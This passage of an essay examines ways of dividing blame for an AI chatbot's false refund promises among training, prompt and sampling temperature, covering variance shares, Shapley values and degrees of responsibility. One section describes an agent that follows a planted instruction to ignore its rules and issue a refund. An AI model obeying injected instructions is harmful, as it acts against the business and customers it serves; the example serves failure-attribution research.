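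The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in error, the prompt for 2%, and the interaction between them for another 2%. Interactions involving the particular lesson accounted for much more, with 19% from the combination of model, lesson and aspect of teaching, and 14% from the combination of model, prompt and lesson. Another 24% was either a four-way interaction or noise, which the researchers could not tell apart because they had only one rating for each combination. Overall, they estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the error. The prompt's 2% is very uncertain because they tried only three prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 58%.

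Hardy and Kim also add up the shares of every component that involves the model or the prompt to get a ceiling on what changing them could achieve. They call this ceiling optimistic because it includes interactions with particular lessons, and a change that helps with one lesson may not help with the next. In a version of the analysis that tracked whether the models rated too high or too low, the ceiling was about 56%, give or take 10 points.

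This is a ceiling on the variation in error, not on the error itself. Error common to every model, prompt and lesson adds nothing to the variance, however large it is, and a new kind of model might remove it. Hardy and Kim suspect that much of the error comes from the similar data on which developers pre-train all these models. They may be right, but a study that includes no differently trained model cannot assign a share of the variation to that cause, just as the flawed run gets no share when it is part of every deployed model's training. The models tend to err in the same direction on the same lesson, which is some evidence of a common cause. As Hardy and Kim acknowledge, this could also reflect noise in the estimates of pupils' learning, because every model's error on a lesson is calculated from the same estimate.

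### Variance and the strength of a cause

Northcott (2008) argues in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* that variance shares are a poor way to rank causes. In his example, which is much like the corn plants, each step up in breed adds 5 units of height and each step up in fertiliser adds 30. When each breed and fertiliser is equally common, analysis of variance (ANOVA) attributes 36 times as much of the variation to fertiliser as to breed.

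A farmer, though, has to choose between particular changes to her crop. Suppose she can afford to raise the share of plants getting the expensive fertiliser from a third to 40%, with the other two fertilisers split equally among the rest. The average height would rise by 3 units, while switching all her plants to the best breed would raise it by 5, so she should choose the breed. If she could instead give half her plants the expensive fertiliser, the average would rise by 7.5 units, and she should choose the fertiliser. The better choice depends on how much fertiliser she can afford, so no single ranking of the two causes is right for both decisions.

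Northcott also objects that people usually care about the level of an outcome rather than its variance. The shop, for example, wants fewer false promises. If all eight versions failed 60% of the time, the variance would be zero and there would be nothing to divide, but the shop would have a much bigger problem than before.

Squaring distorts the comparison in other ways. Training's average effect of 24 points is less than three times temperature's 9, but its variance share is seven times as large. Squaring also removes the sign, so a prompt that lowered the failure rate by 21 points on average would contribute the same variance as one that raised it by 21. The shop therefore can't tell from a variance share alone whether a factor causes failures or prevents them.

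Northcott's more basic objection to using these shares for a single case is that the analysis draws on every cell of the table, while the height of a plant in one cell doesn't depend on the plants in the others. Likewise, training's 36.7% share depends on how often the seven other versions of the chatbot fail, though none of them wrote the false promise that a particular customer received.

These objections seem right if the shop wants to know which cause contributed most to its failures. Northcott accepts that variance is the right measure when someone cares about variance itself, as when a supplier needs plants of uniform height. The test with three AI judges is a similar case because it aimed to make a measurement more precise. The shares showed that most of the uncertainty came from the judges. According to the paper's projections, using three judges and three wordings, instead of one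 of each, would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. The shares give no information about any single answer, but that doesn't matter for deciding how many judges and wordings to use.

### Interactions that the test misses

Another objection is that researchers often assume effects add up when they don't. In *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990), Wahlsten argues that attributing a definite percentage of variation to heredity makes sense only if the effects of heredity and environment are additive. Researchers commonly test for an interaction, find no statistically significant one, and conclude there is none. But the analysis of variance is much more likely to miss a real interaction than a real main effect (the average effect of one factor), so finding an interaction can take a much larger sample.

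In a balanced test like the shop's, the number of runs needed to detect a component is inversely proportional to its variance. In the constructed table, the three-way interaction has a variance of 9 and training has 144, so the shop would need 16 times as many runs to detect the interaction as reliably as it detects the effect of training. If it ran each version only often enough to notice the flawed run, it would probably miss the interaction.

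Interactions are easier to detect in AI than in human genetics, because an engineer can usually repeat a run cheaply. With 100 outputs for each pairing of model and prompt, Haase and colleagues easily detected the interaction between the two. Wahlsten also warned about changing the scale to remove an interaction, as Fisher suggested doing with logarithms, and more runs can't help with that problem. The new scale implies a different causal model and may hide a relationship that has practical uses.

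### When a variance share has a causal meaning

Sesardic (1993), in *Heritability and Causality*, thinks that critics greatly exaggerate these difficulties. He denies that either interaction or dependence on a particular population is a fundamental obstacle to genetic explanations of behaviour. If the objections do hold, he adds, they may damage environmental explanations even more. If the objection from interaction stops the shop from attributing most of the variation to the developer's training, it also seems to stop the developer from attributing most of it to the shop's prompt.

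Lu and Bourrat offer a more exact defence by asking what would happen if someone removed all the genetic differences in a population. In their first example, plants of two genotypes grow in three environments, and the effects of genotype and environment add up. Genotype accounts for 60% of the variance in height. Giving every plant the same genotype reduces the variance by 60%, whichever of the two is chosen, so the variance share correctly predicts the result of the intervention. The share applies only to that population, but Lu and Bourrat think it is still legitimate to ask which actual differences explain the variation we observe there.

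When causes interact, a cause's share of the variance doesn't predict how much the variance would fall if that cause were held fixed. Hogben warned Fisher about this in the 1930s. In Lu and Bourrat's other example, genotype accounts for 50.3% of the variance, but giving every plant the first genotype lowers the variance by 66.4%, and giving every plant the second lowers it by 34.2%. Genotype's share is the average of these two reductions. Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average is useful, since nobody can carry out both interventions at once.

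The refund chatbot is a more extreme case. Removing the flawed run from every version would lower the variance from 392.75 to 2.75, a fall of 99%. Putting every version through the flawed run would also remove all differences in training, but it would raise the variance by 26%. The average of these two changes is a fall of 36.7%, which is exactly training's share but a poor estimate of the effect of either change alone.

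A variance share can also lose its causal meaning when the factors tend to occur together. Suppose that the flawed run adds 30 points to the failure rate and the provoking prompt adds 20, with no interaction between them. Half of all chatbots have the flawed run and half have the provoking prompt. If the two are independent, training contributes 225 to the variance and the prompt contributes 100. Now suppose that 80% of the chatbots with the flawed run have the provoking prompt, but only 20% of the others do. The total variance rises from 325 to 505, and the extra 180 comes from the covariance between the two factors. Training's share of the total is 45% if we leave the covariance out of its contribution and 80% if we include it.

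Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose crediting the covariance to the factor that caused it. If the flawed model annoyed customers and shops responded by adding the provoking prompt, training would have caused the covariance, and its share would be 80%. If shops that already used the provoking prompt chose the flawed model because its reassuring answers suited them, the prompt would have caused the covariance, and training's share would be 45%. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so the shop would have to find out how the prompt and the model came to be used together.

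Their rule has some odd consequences. In one well-known thought experiment, a country refuses to send red-haired children to school, and the children's reading suffers. Lynch and Bourrat count the differences in reading as genetic because the genes for red hair start the chain of events. They think this will seem less odd once people stop assuming that genetic differences can't be changed or that they determine who is morally responsible. By the same reasoning, training's 80% share would not show that the developer was to blame for the prompts that shops wrote.

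## The Shapley value as a rule of division

Variance shares compare the eight versions of the chatbot with one another, but the shop may still want to divide the 60 points of the one version its customers used. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to a similar problem in game theory, where several players earn a sum together and how much each one adds depends on who else is in the group. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the amount the player can expect to add to a group that forms in random order. To apply this to the chatbot, we treat the factors as players and the percentage points of failure as their earnings.

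### Averaging over every order

We can add the three factors to the clean chatbot in six orders. In each order, we credit each factor with the rise in the failure rate when we add it.

| Order of joining | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, S | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| T, S, P | 4 | 52 | 4 |
| P, T, S | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| P, S, T | 56 | 2 | 2 |
| S, T, P | 8 | 52 | 0 |
| S, P, T | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 26 | 23 | 11 |

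The averages are the Shapley values, with 26 points for the flawed fine-tuning run, 23 for the provoking prompt and 11 for the high temperature. They add up to 60, as does every row.

With more factors, it is quicker to group the orders, because what a factor adds depends only on which others are already there. If there are n factors and v(A) is the failure rate when the set of factors A is present, the Shapley value of factor i is

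$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr)$$

Here N is the set of all factors and |A| is the number of factors in A. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in A come before factor i, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains when applying the formula to teams of language models. Training joins first in a third of the orders, second after the prompt in a sixth, second after temperature in a sixth, and last in a third. Weighting its contribution in each case by these proportions gives a Shapley value of 4/3 + 28/6 + 8/6 + 56/3 = 26.

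The engineer who removed factors from the failing system got a total of 138 points, and the one who added them to the clean system got 6. If both worked through all six orders, they would agree, because removing factors in one order gives each factor the same credit as adding them in the reverse order. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) starts from the failing system. It treats possible repairs as the players and assigns a group of repairs a higher value the more likely the group is to correct the failure.

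### Four requirements that leave one rule

Random orders don't correspond to anything in how the chatbot was made, so defenders of the Shapley value usually argue for it by showing that it is the only rule that meets four requirements, called axioms.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the total, which is 60 points here. *Symmetry* requires equal shares for two factors that make the same difference in every combination, regardless of who controls them or which came first. The *null player* axiom assigns a share of zero to a factor that never changes the failure rate. The high temperature is not a null player, even though it adds nothing on its own, because it adds 30 points when the other two factors are present.

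*Additivity* requires a factor's shares of two separate failure rates to add up to its share of the combined rate. For example, suppose the shop's chatbot falsely promises full refunds in some runs and partial refunds in others. The shop could divide each rate among the factors separately or divide the combined rate, and each factor's total share would be the same.

We can see why these axioms leave only one rule by splitting the 60 points according to which factors must be present for them to appear. The flawed run produces 4 points by itself and the provoking prompt produces 2. Together they produce 30, so 24 points appear only when both are present. Another 4 points require both training and temperature, and 2 require both the prompt and temperature. These pieces total 36 points, and the remaining 24 appear only when all three factors are present.

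The 24 points that need both training and the prompt are divided equally between those two factors, 12 each. Temperature makes no difference to this piece, so its share is zero by the null player axiom. Training and the prompt have interchangeable roles in it, so their shares are equal by symmetry, and by efficiency the shares must add up to 24. The same reasoning determines how every other piece is divided, and by additivity each factor's total is the sum of its shares.

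| Factors that the points need | Points | To T | To P | To S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| T and P | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| T and S | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| P and S | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T, P and S | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 26 | 23 | 11 |

Single factors account for only 6 of the 60 points. The other 54 come from interactions, so nine tenths of this division depends on splitting each interaction evenly among the factors involved.

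Critics attack the additivity axiom most. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and cite a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as one that gives nothing to null players and splits the whole equally among everyone else. Each of the three factors would then get 20 points. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is useless even where effects add up. It would also give 20 points each to factors that separately contribute 30, 20 and 10.

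Additivity seems reasonable for failure rates when the shop can count two kinds of failure separately. But the proof also applies the axiom to pieces that can't be counted. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether a false promise belongs to the 24 points that need two factors or to the 24 that need three.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, had already avoided the problem by replacing both additivity and the null player axiom with *strong monotonicity*. If a factor adds at least as much to every combination in one table as it does in another, its share in the first table must be at least as large. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency. His condition is easier to accept for a chatbot. If a second flawed training run raised the failure rate by more than the first under every prompt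 and temperature, it would be strange for training's share to fall.

### Shapley effects

The same rule can divide the variation among the eight versions. For three factors that vary independently, *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives each factor its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Training gets its own variance of 144, half of the 81 it shares with the prompt, half of the 16 it shares with temperature and a third of the 9 that all three share. These add up to 195.5, or 49.8% of the total variance of 392.75. The prompt gets 40.7% and temperature 9.5%. Statisticians call these percentages *Shapley effects*. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes the equal division of interactions as an "egalitarian principle".

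The Shapley effects differ from the shares of the 60 points, which are 43%, 38% and 18%. Temperature's share of the failing chatbot's rate is nearly twice its share of the variance, because temperature makes its largest difference in that version. Like other variance shares, Shapley effects also depend on the population of versions the shop deploys, but the shares of the 60 points do not.

Shapley effects have the advantage of still adding up to 100% when factors tend to occur together. In the earlier chatbot example, the flawed run adds 30 points, the provoking prompt adds 20, and most chatbots with one also have the other. Lynch and Bourrat's rule gave training 45% or 80% of the variance, depending on whether the prompt or the training had caused the two to occur together. A factor's Shapley effect is the average of the variance it explains when we learn its state first and the variance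 it explains when we learn its state second. Training explains 441 of the total variance of 505 when it comes first and 144 when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 292.5, or 58% of the total.

The shop can calculate the 58% without knowing why the factors occur together, so the figure does not reflect the reason. The factors in this example do not interact, yet training's share differs from the 69% (225 of 325) it would have if they were independent. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from dependence between the factors.

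### Counting sufficient sets

A rival rule combines a legal test of causation with a measure of voting power. Under the legal test, called NESS, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that were all present. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger when any two of them could have done it. No single walker was necessary, but all three are causes under the NESS test because each was necessary to a pair that was strong enough.

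We can turn this test into shares by counting the sufficient sets to which each factor is necessary, then scaling the counts to add up to 100%. The result is the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure how often a voter can decide a result. Suppose a chatbot has a flawed training run and four bad instructions in its system prompt, and either the flawed run or any three of the instructions would be certain to make it fail. Training is necessary to 11 sufficient sets, which contain training and at most two instructions. Each instruction is necessary to 3 sets. Training therefore gets 11/23, or 48%, and each instruction gets 13%. The Shapley value gives training 60% and each instruction 10%, because it weights each set by how many orders of adding the factors lead to it.

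Defenders of the Penrose-Banzhaf index favor it because the causal test identifies sets of conditions without ordering the conditions. They also reject additivity for single events. Merging two games produces a new causal structure, and they see no reason why a factor's share there should be the sum of its shares in the old ones.

We can extend the index to failure rates by taking the equally weighted average of what a factor adds in each of the four combinations of the other two. This gives 24 points for training, 21 for the prompt and 9 for temperature, the same average effects as in the analysis of variance. They add up to 54, so we have to scale them up to total 60, which makes them 26.7, 23.3 and 10. For this chatbot, the two rules give nearly the same division.

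Scaling violates Young's condition because it can change a factor's share even when what that factor adds stays the same. Suppose the prompt and temperature together caused failures in 24% of runs instead of 4%, and all three factors in 80% instead of 60%. Training would add as much to every combination as before, so its Shapley value would still be 26, but its scaled Penrose-Banzhaf share would fall from 26.7 to 25.9.

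### Dividing one failed run among its steps

So far the Shapley value has divided a failure rate. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies it to a single failed run of a multi-step AI agent. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The refund step only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

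Shah describes the run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's state consists of its system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. The language model draws an action at random given that state, and the tool returns a result. At the end, a function supplied by the user scores the outcome from 0 to 1. An investigator can intervene at any step in five ways:

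- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the history
- swap in a different model from that step onwards.

The agent continues from there. Since its later actions are random too, the software repeats the continuation many times and reports how often it ends badly, with a confidence interval.

The basic method is to keep the steps before step k, redraw step k and see whether the failure becomes less common. This can mislead because the agent also redraws every later step. In the refund example, redrawing the harmless order lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the lookup would appear to have caused the failure. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing from any later step no longer clearly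 prevents the failure. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run in which the middle step decided the outcome, and the rule picked that step.

When a failure needs two steps to go wrong, attributing it to only one is wrong. Dividing the failure between them raises the same problem as with the shop's two engineers. If we hold one step at its bad action and redraw the other, the redrawn step looks fully responsible. This is true whichever step we redraw, so the two effects add up to about twice the total. If we measure each step's effect while the other is also redrawn, each looks irrelevant.

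Shah solves this by calculating Shapley values for the steps. A step counts as present when the software holds it at its actual action, and as absent when the agent redraws it. Trying every order would take too long in a run with many steps, so the software samples random orders, pairs each with its reverse, and averages what each step adds to the chance of failure. It estimates that chance again each time the same set of steps comes up. Reusing the first estimate would save runs but hide the random error, making the shares look too certain.

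To check the method, Shah built an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Failure is certain when both are held at their bad actions. If each step goes wrong with probability q when redrawn, redrawing both gives a failure rate of q², so the total to divide is 1 − q². Shah reports this total as 0.91, which implies that q is 0.3 and each step's exact Shapley value is 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step, and its estimates added up to 0.909.

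This is good evidence that the software calculates Shapley values correctly on a simple case, but it isn't independent evidence that an equal split is right, because Shah assumes equal shares are the truth the method should recover. A real agent is also harder to replay, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools so that redrawing a step doesn't issue a second refund.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, use Shapley values to assign blame when a team of agents fails. They multiply each agent's Shapley value by how much the result would improve in a simulation where that agent performs normally, and blame the agent with the highest score. A second part of their method then looks for the decisive step. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people have marked the decisive mistake, the full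 method found the right step in 36.2% of cases with computer-generated teams and 18.2% with hand-built teams. Without the Shapley values, the figure for computer-generated teams fell to 24.5%. The values seem to help find a culprit, but Who&When marks only one correct culprit per run, so we can't use it to check whether the shares are right.

### From steps to training and prompts

All the steps in Shah's method come from the same weights, system prompt and sampling setting. If the method assigns half of the failure to one step, the shop learns when the run went wrong, but not whether the training or the prompt caused the bad action at that step.

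Two of Shah's interventions could extend the method. An investigator could edit the history to replace the provoking system prompt with a neutral one, or swap in the model from before the flawed training run. Doing either at the first step and letting the run continue to the end would give the failure rates in the constructed table. Holding later steps at their recorded actions would be a mistake, because the replacement model might almost never take those actions.

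The investigator would need access to the earlier model, which the developer may not have released, and would have to decide what counts as a neutral prompt. The investigator would also need a sixth intervention for temperature, because none of the five changes the sampling setting.

The shop would also need more than 800 runs to show reliably whether training or the prompt has the larger share. With 100 runs for each of the eight versions, training's Shapley value of 26 would have a standard error of about 2 points, and the 3-point difference between training and the prompt would have a similar standard error.

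Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to agents: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. Liu tried each combination on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, and measured success instead of failure, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a small Llama model, the Shapley value was 0.177 for tools and −0.029 for planning, so planning made the answers worse on average.

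Negative shares can be informative. A warning in the shop's prompt that prevented false promises should have a negative share of the failure rate. But negative shares make percentages hard to interpret. Liu drops the minus signs and reports that tools account for 70% of the total. With the signs kept, the five values add up to 0.164, and tools account for 108% of that.

### The even split

Lewontin objected that when causes interact, nothing in the outcome determines how to divide it among them. The Shapley value settles the division with its symmetry axiom. The axiom can be defended here because the 24 points that need both training and the prompt disappear if we remove either one. If someone has to divide those points using only the table, giving more to one factor would be arbitrary.

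As with the mortar mixer's pay, the lack of any reason to favour either factor is a good argument for adopting an even split, but it is not evidence that the two factors contributed equally.

The even split also hides a difference that matters for repairs. Suppose one chatbot fails 60% of the time when it has both the flawed run and the provoking prompt, and never otherwise. Another fails 60% of the time when it has either or both, and never otherwise. Each factor gets 30 points in both cases, but fixing either factor prevents all of the first chatbot's failures, while the second chatbot needs both fixed. A table of pieces would show this difference. The first chatbot has a single piece of 60 points, which needs both factors. The second has 60 points for each factor alone and −60 for the pair, which corrects for counting the same failures twice.

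Removal does even worse when an outcome is overdetermined. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so removal credits each with zero. The Shapley value credits each with a third of the 14 points.

Kumar and colleagues object that people often want an uneven answer. In an example they borrow, a beetle species grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because the wings would not have grown long without it, whereas either mutation could have been missing as long as the other was present. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with dividing the outcome into shares, but the conflict is smaller than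 they suggest, because the Shapley value favours a factor that nothing else could replace. For a beetle with both mutations, it gives two thirds to the temperature and a sixth to each mutation. Shapley got the same numbers for a market with one left glove and two right gloves, in which only a matching pair can be sold.

### Giving some orders more weight

Someone who thinks the causal order matters can drop symmetry. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) defines *asymmetric Shapley values*, which average over the orders with unequal weights. A common choice is to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. In a mobile phone network, for instance, a base station's settings affect its load, which affects connection quality. All three may predict a customer's complaint equally well, but an engineer looking for the root cause would want the settings to get the credit.

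Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, show that fixing the order of the causes can backfire. It works when the causes carry the same information, because the first one in the order then gets all the credit. But when causes have an effect only in combination, the last one gets all the credit. For example, if an outcome is the product of two independent inputs, each centred on zero, the second input gets all the credit even though both contributed equally.

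The refund chatbot has the same problem. If an auditor decides that training should always come first because it happened first, training gets 4 points, the prompt 39 and temperature 17. This rule is meant to give more credit to the root cause, but it cuts training's share from 26 points to 4.

Kelen and colleagues write that such interactions "cannot be attributed cleanly to any of the involved variables", which is close to Lewontin's view. They recommend fitting a model in which effects can only add up, and reporting separately any further variance that the full model explains. In their data from a real phone network, this was only 2.8 of the 52 units of variance that the full model explained. For the eight versions of the refund chatbot, their method would not divide the 30% of the variance that comes from interactions.

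### Combinations that nobody uses

The Shapley value averages over every combination of factors, including some that never occur. Kumar and colleagues discuss this problem in programs that explain a classifier's decisions by changing some of its inputs. These changes can produce impossible cases, such as a person whose recorded age and date of birth don't match, and the classifier's response to these cases affects the explanation. They cite research in which a model discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that its explanations looked fair. They also show that listing the same cause twice can change every share.

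*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature that appears in no irreducible explanation of a decision can get a higher Shapley value than features that do. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that one reason is that the calculation includes sets of features it should exclude.

These results apply less directly to the shop, which can run all eight versions of its chatbot and doesn't have to guess what happens when a factor is absent. The problem in the *Refutation* cannot arise if the failure is all-or-nothing and adding factors never prevents it. A factor that belongs to no minimal sufficient set then never changes the outcome, so its share is zero under the null player axiom.

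Even so, it is unclear why the shop should care about all the combinations equally. *Compositional RL* interprets a model's Shapley value as its expected usefulness across all the teams it might join, which makes sense for a model that will join many teams. The failing chatbot has only one combination of factors. In training's share, the flawed run's effect on an otherwise clean chatbot gets a weight of one third, the same as its effect on the chatbot that failed, though the shop may never have considered using the otherwise clean one.

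Kumar and colleagues also warn that people can't infer from a factor's large Shapley value what would happen if they changed that factor, and they cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood such values and still relied on them. A manager at the shop who sees that temperature's share is 11 points could easily expect a lower temperature to reduce the failure rate from 60% to 49%, when it would reduce it to 30%.

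## Grading what each factor changed in a single failure

We can give each factor its own grade, according to what would have happened in that one run without it, instead of dividing the failure among the factors. The grades don't have to add up to a fixed total, because each is based on removing a different factor.

Sober asks how much difference a cause made. In a single case, we can test this by removing the cause, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Lawyers call this the but-for test. A conversation either contains a false promise or doesn't, so each factor either passes or fails. If the promise required both the flawed fine-tuning run and the provoking prompt, both factors pass. Lewontin's objection doesn't apply here, because the test doesn't divide the failure among the factors.

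The but-for test gives strange results when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes were each enough for it. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which a barrister aimed a gun at the police, and marksmen shot him dead. Each of his three wounds would have killed him. He would still have died if any one marksman had held fire, so by the but-for test none of the shots caused his death.

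### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this problem by asking how different the situation would have to be for a factor to decide the outcome. We may first change some of the other factors, as long as the failure still happens while the factor in question stays in place. Let k be the smallest number of such changes after which removing the factor would prevent the failure. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

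$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If no set of changes would make the factor decisive, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could reverse the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the siege, each marksman's degree is 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold fire. The marksmen would not have fired if the barrister hadn't aimed at them, so his degree is 1 and the four degrees add up to 2.

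The Shapley value split the failure equally between the flawed training run and the provoking prompt, both for a chatbot that fails only when it has both and for one that fails when it has either. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases. When both factors are present, each has a degree of 1 in the chatbot that needs both to fail, and 1/2 in the chatbot that needs only one. If factors can cause failures but never prevent them, a factor's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the number of changes in the smallest set that prevents the failure, includes a change to that factor, and would not work without it.

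Factors with the same degree can still differ in other ways. Take the earlier chatbot, which fails if it has the flawed training run or any three of its four bad instructions. The smallest repair is to undo the training run and delete two instructions. Every factor belongs to some repair of this size, so all five have a degree of 1/3. But every repair must undo the training run, while any particular instruction can stay. The Shapley value reflects this difference by giving training a much larger share.

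The degree of responsibility also depends on how much detail the causal model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the model includes only who threw, each of them has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we allow an imagined case in which Billy throws accurately but misses.

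Similarly, suppose the provoking prompt leads a chatbot to open its reply with a false promise, and the flawed training would otherwise have led it to make the same promise at the end. Removing either factor alone would not prevent the failure, so failure rates can't distinguish this case from one in which both factors produced the same sentence. An investigator would have to look at how the reply developed.

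### Degree of blame

Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing all the relevant facts. To account for a person's uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

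We can apply this to the shop, with the temperature already high and the other two factors behaving as in the constructed table. Suppose that when the shop wrote the provoking prompt, it thought there was a 10% chance that its model was flawed. If the model was clean, the prompt would be responsible for failures in 4% of conversations. If the model was flawed, the prompt's expected degree of responsibility over all conversations would be 0.56, assuming that a single random number decides each outcome, as explained below. The shop's degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.09. If the shop had known about the flaw, its degree of blame would have been 0.56.

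Blame may depend more on what someone should have known than on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know this, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. A customer could similarly argue that the shop should have tested its prompt with the model before using it. Their degree of blame leaves out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, so it is not a complete account of moral blame.

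### The probability that a factor was necessary

In practice, an investigator may have good estimates of the failure rates but not know what would have happened in a particular run. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study what such rates can reveal about individual cases. They define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. If the failure rate is r₁ with the factor and r₀ without it, then under two assumptions

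$$\text{necessity} = \frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

One assumption is no confounding, meaning that runs with and without the factor don't differ in some other way that affects failure. The other is that the factor never prevents a failure that would have happened without it.

In the constructed table, the provoking prompt's probability of necessity is (60 − 8)/60, or 87%. Training's is 56/60, or 93%, and temperature's is 30/60, or 50%.

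These percentages add up to 230%. Epidemiologists use the same formula and often call the result an attributable fraction. Rothman and Greenland applied it to smoking and drinking. Tian and Pearl think the name is misleading because the formula compares two statistics and measures attribution only if the causal assumptions hold.

Chockler and Halpern reach the same answer in a simple case. A farmer sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches one. A third of such colds would not have happened without the insecticide, so the farmer's degree of blame, calculated after the event, is 1/3. If the cold costs the neighbour $300, this suggests damages of $100.

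An engineer can easily avoid confounding by replaying the same complaint under different conditions, but it is harder to avoid with records of real conversations. Suppose half of a shop's conversations use the provoking prompt and 60% of those fail, while only 8% of the others do. The formula gives (60 − 8)/60, or 87%. But suppose the shop uses the provoking prompt for its most difficult complaints, and 16% of these would have failed even with a neutral prompt. The right figure is then (60 − 16)/60, or 73%. Tian and Pearl show how to make this correction by combining the records with an experiment. In this case, 12% of all conversations would fail in an experiment that used the neutral prompt for everyone.

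The assumption that a factor never prevents failure is harder to check, because nobody observes the same run both with and without the factor. If we drop it, the failure rates give only a range for each factor's probability of necessity, because the draws that fail without a factor may be different from the draws that fail with it. The range is 93% to 100% for training, 87% to 100% for the prompt, and 50% to 100% for temperature. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the failure rates which factor was most likely to have been necessary.

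Courts have often required proof that an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease before holding someone responsible for it. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%, so the courts' rule is a cautious way to apply the standard of "more probable than not". The high temperature exactly doubles the failure rate, so it would just miss the courts' threshold, although its probability of necessity could be much higher than 50%.

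### Sufficiency and other measures

Tian and Pearl also define the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that adding a factor would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. Under the same two assumptions,

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}$$

When training and the prompt are already in place and the temperature is low, 70 runs in 100 don't fail. Raising the temperature would make 30 of those 70 fail, so its probability of sufficiency is 43%. This probability is 0 for the otherwise clean chatbot, because high temperature causes no failures by itself.

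| | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in failure rate on removal (points) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Necessity (%) | 93 | 87 | 50 |
| Sufficiency when the other two are present (%) | 58 | 57 | 43 |
| Sufficiency on the clean chatbot (%) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

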